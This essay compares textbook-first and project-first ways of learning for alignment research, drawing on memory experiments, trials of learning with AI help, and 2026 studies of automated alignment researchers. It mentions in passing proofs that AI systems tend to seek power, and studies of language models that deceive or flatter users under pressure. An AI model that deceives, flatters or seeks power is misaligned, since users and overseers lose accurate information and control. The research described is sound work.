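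In the same essay, Turner says he is proud of having learned a lot of mathematics, even though he felt insecure about it at first. He is also proud of having turned a vague idea, that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power, into something he could prove. He doesn't say how much his textbooks contributed to those proofs, but he probably needed a good deal of mathematics to write them. So his regret is mainly about why he studied and what he put off, and it would be wrong to cite him as thinking the mathematics was wasted.

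In the summer of 2019, the researcher Daniel Filan suggested that Turner draw up an end-to-end picture of the alignment problem. Turner felt uncomfortable because he didn't know where many of the pieces belonged, and he put the exercise off, telling himself it would make more sense to read more alignment papers and refine his views gradually. He now calls this "a rationalization, plain and simple", because nobody ever feels ready for it. His excuse was reading papers, so the danger isn't limited to textbooks.

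Research can also be a form of avoidance. Turner says he kept to comfortable problems with clear boundaries because proving new theorems felt good, and that he should have moved on from two of his main research topics much earlier. The plateau Schulman describes is a similar comfort zone, in which researchers rely on methods they already know, and he recommends study as the way out. People can avoid something by reading a textbook or by running another small experiment, so the remedy depends on which has become the easy option.

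One commenter on Turner's essay thought he was being too hard on himself. The commenter argued that catching up with more knowledgeable people is a normal part of a doctorate and usually a good way to find out what one needs to know. They worried that readers would take Turner's list of mistakes as advice to do the opposite from the start.

Another commenter had spent a lot of time studying science, largely because it was exciting, and guessed that applied mathematics and computer science would have been more useful per hour. The commenter still advised young people to spend some of their time on whatever they enjoy most, because they will learn it much more efficiently. If a student learns twice as much per hour from an enjoyable subject, it is the better choice as long as each thing learned is more than half as useful as what the other subject would teach.

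## Where the two views part, and the evidence

A direct test of Schulman's and Nanda's advice would assign beginners at random to one of the two plans and compare their research a few years later. None of the studies below did that, and such a trial would be hard to run. If 30% of one group went on to publish a paper and 40% of the other, the trial would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The existing evidence covers narrower points, such as how much people remember of what they read.

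### Textbooks and recent research

In a LessWrong discussion of a possible journal for alignment research, several people said they would like a textbook too. One participant objected that textbooks almost never cover the last ten years of research, and that alignment had little older work to include.

Ten years is now too pessimistic for deep learning. Simon Prince's *Understanding Deep Learning* (2023) has chapters on transformers, which date from 2017, and on diffusion models, a kind of image generator whose modern form dates from 2020. Nathan Lambert's online *RLHF Book* covers reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. It explains Schulman's PPO and a variant of it, GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek published in 2024. AI safety also has a general textbook, Dan Hendrycks's *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*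 (2024).

These books still leave gaps. Prince's came out before AI companies began large-scale training of models to reason at length before answering. Lambert can revise his online book as the field changes, but an author who adds a result within a year hasn't had time to see whether it lasts, and much of a textbook's efficiency comes from leaving out results that don't. Hendrycks writes for readers from many disciplines, so someone who wants to run experiments on models will need other material.

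The same participant doubted that alignment researchers agree on enough to fill the opening chapters. Embedded agency (the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about) has different basics from preference learning (the study of how a machine can infer what people want). Others replied that psychology textbooks routinely present several incompatible theories, and that each approach could have its own book. Lambert's book in effect does this for one approach.

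Schulman's advice depends less on recent textbooks than the objection implies. The latest editions of his two favorites, *Numerical Optimization* and *Elements of Information Theory*, came out in 2006, eleven years before he wrote the guide, yet the material in them helped him produce TRPO. A textbook's age matters much more to someone looking for a research problem, and Schulman recommends papers for that.

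### How much readers learn

The density argument compares hours per idea, on the assumption that a reader who has gone through an idea has learned it. Andy Matuschak, a designer of learning software, disputes this in *Why books don't work* (2019). He argues that books, like lectures, seem to rely on people absorbing knowledge through exposure, though few students master a subject from lectures without also doing problems. Textbooks contain problems, but someone studying alone has to choose which ones to do, judge the answers, and notice what they need to review. Matuschak and the physicist Michael Nielsen built an alternative, an online introduction to quantum computing with review questions that repeat at increasing intervals.

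Critics on LessWrong complained that Matuschak offered very little data and generalized from a few people's trouble with remembering books. One reader, who reads about 70 books a year, claimed to be able to explain their contents and how they fit together. Another thought healthy readers do the missing work themselves, for instance by applying a principle to a case the book doesn't discuss. So both sides agree that readers have to do something with the text, but they disagree about how many do, which neither side had measured.

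Reading times give a partial answer. In *Less Is More*, Gordon, Lysecky and Vahid (2023) used digital computer science textbooks that record how long students spend on each passage. In a widely used book with long explanations, students read passages of up to 200 words at about 200 words a minute, a typical rate. They read passages of 600 words or more at about 800 words a minute, which suggests skimming. At those speeds, a student spends less time on a 600-word passage (45 seconds) than on a 200-word one (a minute). In a second textbook, which kept its passages under 250 words, students read at about 200 words a minute throughout.

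Gordon and colleagues measured time, not how much students learned, and the two books may differ in more than the length of their passages. zyBooks, which hosts the study, sells textbooks with short passages and many interactive questions. Students with assigned reading may also skim more than someone who chose the book. Still, most of the books on the reading lists consist of long explanations. In the earlier example with invented numbers, learning 20 ideas took 100 hours from papers and 50 from a textbook. If a reader skims the textbook and learns only 10 of its ideas, each idea takes 5 hours, the same as with the papers. People skim papers too, so the textbook loses its advantage only if they skim it much more.

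In a classic psychology experiment, Roediger and Karpicke (2006, *Test-Enhanced Learning*) had undergraduates study a short passage and then either reread it or write down whatever they could remember, without feedback. The table shows the share of the passage's ideas that each group recalled on a final test.

| Delay before the final test | Reread the passage | Wrote it down from memory |
|---|---|---|
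| 5 minutes | 81% | 75% |
| 2 days | 54% | 68% |
| 1 week | 42% | 56% |

Rereading led to better recall after five minutes, which may be why it feels effective. In a second experiment, some students studied a passage in four sessions, while others studied it once and then recalled it three times. A week later, the first group remembered 40% of the passage and the second 61%, although the first group had expected to remember more.

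One of the passages was about sea otters, not a technical subject like constrained optimization, and remembering a fact is easier than recognizing when a method applies. But the result agrees with the experience of the biochemistry student who took careful notes but remembered almost nothing. It also supports practicing recall under both views. A foundations-first reader should spend much of the textbook time on exercises with the book closed, and a project-first learner already practices recall when having to explain a technique without looking it up.

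Exercises are harder to use alone than this suggests. *Thoughts on Better Textbooks*, an essay by a frustrated self-studier, calls learning alone from a textbook "a deeply ineffective experience". The writer guesses that a typical book contains several thousand facts, of which an expert knows perhaps a few hundred by heart, and a beginner can't tell which ones. Often nothing marks the few end-of-chapter problems that everyone should solve, either, and without solutions a reader can't check their work. Schulman credits textbook authors with selecting and ordering the material, but by this account they often don't show beginners which facts and problems matter most. A published course with problem sets and solutions would provide some of that guidance.

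The same essay considers using the textbook as a reference, opened only when a project requires it. The project then determines which sections and problems matter, much as Nanda recommends. But the writer acknowledges that a person needs some expertise to recognize what knowledge they lack and where to find it. One way around this is to read the table of contents and chapter introductions early, then study a chapter properly when it becomes relevant to a project.

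### What different kinds of work require

Beginners in alignment theory often can't postpone learning the mathematics, because the research questions are mathematical. A newcomer to Kosoy's research program who doesn't know functional analysis may be unable to tell what a theorem claims, let alone which gap to fill first. In empirical work, a beginner can usually get a result first and learn what it means afterward.

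A recent experiment gives an idea of what finding out can involve. In August 2026 Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods that reduce failures such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) in small language models. They scored each method by how much of the gap to a perfect result it closed on each benchmark:

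closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

If a model passes 60% of the tests before training and 80% after, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over three to five benchmarks, which falls sharply when a method does poorly on one of them. With fractions of 0.8, 0.8 and 0.05, the ordinary average is 0.55 but the geometric mean is 0.32.

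None of this is advanced, but Chen and colleagues also raise a harder statistical point. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure, and the best of so many noisy scores overstates how well that method works. Suppose all 150 methods were equally good and random error typically shifted each score by 5 percentage points. The winner would then score about 13 points above its true value. A beginner working on a project might never notice this problem, because a high score gives them no reason to think they have something to learn. Someone who has studied statistics is more likely to test the winner again on fresh data, as Chen and colleagues did with separate audits of the trained models.

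Empirical work also raises conceptual questions that neither a coding tutorial nor a mathematics book covers. Chen and colleagues define deception as a model stating something it "privately knows to be false" when pressured. A researcher who uses that definition has to decide what would count as a model knowing something. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives detecting deception as an example of research that is hard to check, because it requires attributing beliefs and intentions to models. For such questions, a beginner in empirical research may get more from philosophy or careful alignment papers than from another course in linear algebra.

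These differences are a reason to choose a kind of research before a reading list, although a beginner may need a short project or two to find out which kind suits them.

### Studying with AI

Schulman has changed how he searches the literature since he wrote the guide. According to a daily.dev summary of his December 2025 interview with Cursor, which makes an AI programming tool, he uses GPT-5 Pro for literature searches and to develop ideas. When he has an idea, he sends the model a batch of questions about it, or writes a paragraph and asks for a fuller version. He also considers a lab notebook even more useful now, according to TeamDay's profile, because a researcher can paste it into a model and ask for feedback.

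A model that explains unfamiliar notation weakens the density argument, since it lowers the overhead of each paper. If a model cuts the overhead in the earlier example from 3 hours to half an hour, 20 papers take 20 × (0.5 + 2) = 50 hours, the same as the textbook. The model would help with the textbook's notation too, so the book might still take slightly less time. It is less clear that a model helps with the plateau Schulman worried about. He starts his searches from an idea he already has, and he knows enough to judge the answers. Someone who has never heard of constrained optimization can describe a problem and ask what methods apply, but they first have to suspect that a better method exists.

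Several randomized trials have tested how having AI do part of the work affects learning. Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, studied nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey who were practicing mathematics. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A second chatbot withheld answers and gave hints prepared with teachers. Its users did 127% better in practice than students without AI, but only about as well on the exam.

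Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI impacts skill formation*, ran a trial closer to machine learning research, in which programmers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant understood the library less well afterwards and were not significantly faster on average. The ways of using the assistant that preserved learning were those that kept the programmer thinking. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes the same pattern across controlled experiments. AI help can raise performance on the task while later unaided ability stays flat or falls, and the effects vary greatly with how people use it. The paper doesn't conclude that AI is eroding skills in general. Companies' usage data show what people do with the skills they have, but not whether they are forming new ones.

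These trials lasted a few sessions at most, and none followed participants into research. They are still relevant to reimplementation, which Schulman recommended at a time when learners had to write the code themselves. A coding agent can now produce a working version of PPO in minutes. The learner can still compare the program's scores with the published ones, but has skipped the work that was supposed to produce the understanding.

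The learner can keep that work by writing the central few lines and leaving the rest to the agent. In PPO, those lines compare two quantities. Let r be the ratio of new to old action probabilities and A the advantage, which is positive for a better-than-expected action. The algorithm maximizes

min(r × A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2) × A)

where "clip" holds r between 0.8 and 1.2. Take A = 1. If r has risen to 1.5, the smaller quantity is 1.2, which stays constant as r changes, so the policy has no reason to make the action still more likely. If r has fallen to 0.5, the smaller quantity is 0.5, which increases with r, so training pushes the probability of this good action back up. Now suppose someone leaves out the "min" and keeps only the clipped term. At r = 0.5 that term is 0.8 and constant, and the policy gets no correction for having moved the wrong way. The program still runs, and may even learn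 something. A learner who predicts what will happen without the "min", and then has the agent run both versions, gets the quick feedback Schulman wanted and has to understand the algorithm to make the prediction.

### Judgment when AI runs the experiments

Agents can now do much more than reimplement a paper. For each of ten alignment failures, Chen and colleagues ran five agents in parallel for up to 48 hours. For comparison, they collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety and had up to eight hours to develop a method. The ideas covered seven of the failures, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. In 30 further runs, agents that started from a researcher's idea did no better than agents that chose their own direction.

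The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The human researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents could try again about 150 times. The agents also had a clear score to improve. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* cautions that even the follow-up audits are proxies for real-world misalignment, and that nobody tested whether the gains survive extensive further training. The study also doesn't show that reading has become unnecessary. Every run began with four "librarian" agents surveying the literature, and the agents kept searching it before each new proposal. Because runs with and without human ideas used the same kind of survey, the experiment can't show how much the reading contributed.

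AI is much weaker at judging whether a project is worth doing, which someone has to do where no benchmark exists. For the TASTE test, Baig and colleagues had experienced safety researchers score AI-written research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and score the proposals again. Models had to pick which of two proposals the researchers preferred. Human agreement on the 92 proposal pairs is an estimated 77%. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, so even its score is hard to tell from guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leaders on general tests of AI agents.

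The human figure is less impressive than it looks. Before the discussions, estimated agreement among the researchers was 53%, barely above chance. It rose to 68% after discussion, when Baig and colleagues counted only judgments made with strong confidence, and to 77% when they also excluded pairs with close scores. Some disagreements came from one person misreading a proposal, others from real differences over whether a technique would work. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that neither the people, who had only about ten minutes per proposal, nor the model, which couldn't search the web, could form a considered opinion. The increase after discussion may be the most useful finding for a beginner. It fits Schulman's advice to assess papers with people who know the subject better, though more agreement doesn't show that the judgments were more accurate.

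Neither study recorded what its researchers had read, so neither can show whether textbooks or projects produce good judgment. *IdeaTaste* (2026) studied research taste by giving AI agents the literature of a research area up to the end of 2025, having them write more than 90,000 proposals, and comparing these with the papers the same community published in 2026. The agents were better at anticipating the community's general directions than the concrete approaches it pursued. This measure favors proposals that resemble what other people are about to publish, which is the kind of project Schulman warns against. But when experts reviewed the work without knowing who had written it, they gave the lowest ratings to AI proposals that resembled no human paper. An idea nobody else is pursuing may be weak, so a beginner who avoids popular topics still needs a way to judge whether an unusual idea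 is good.
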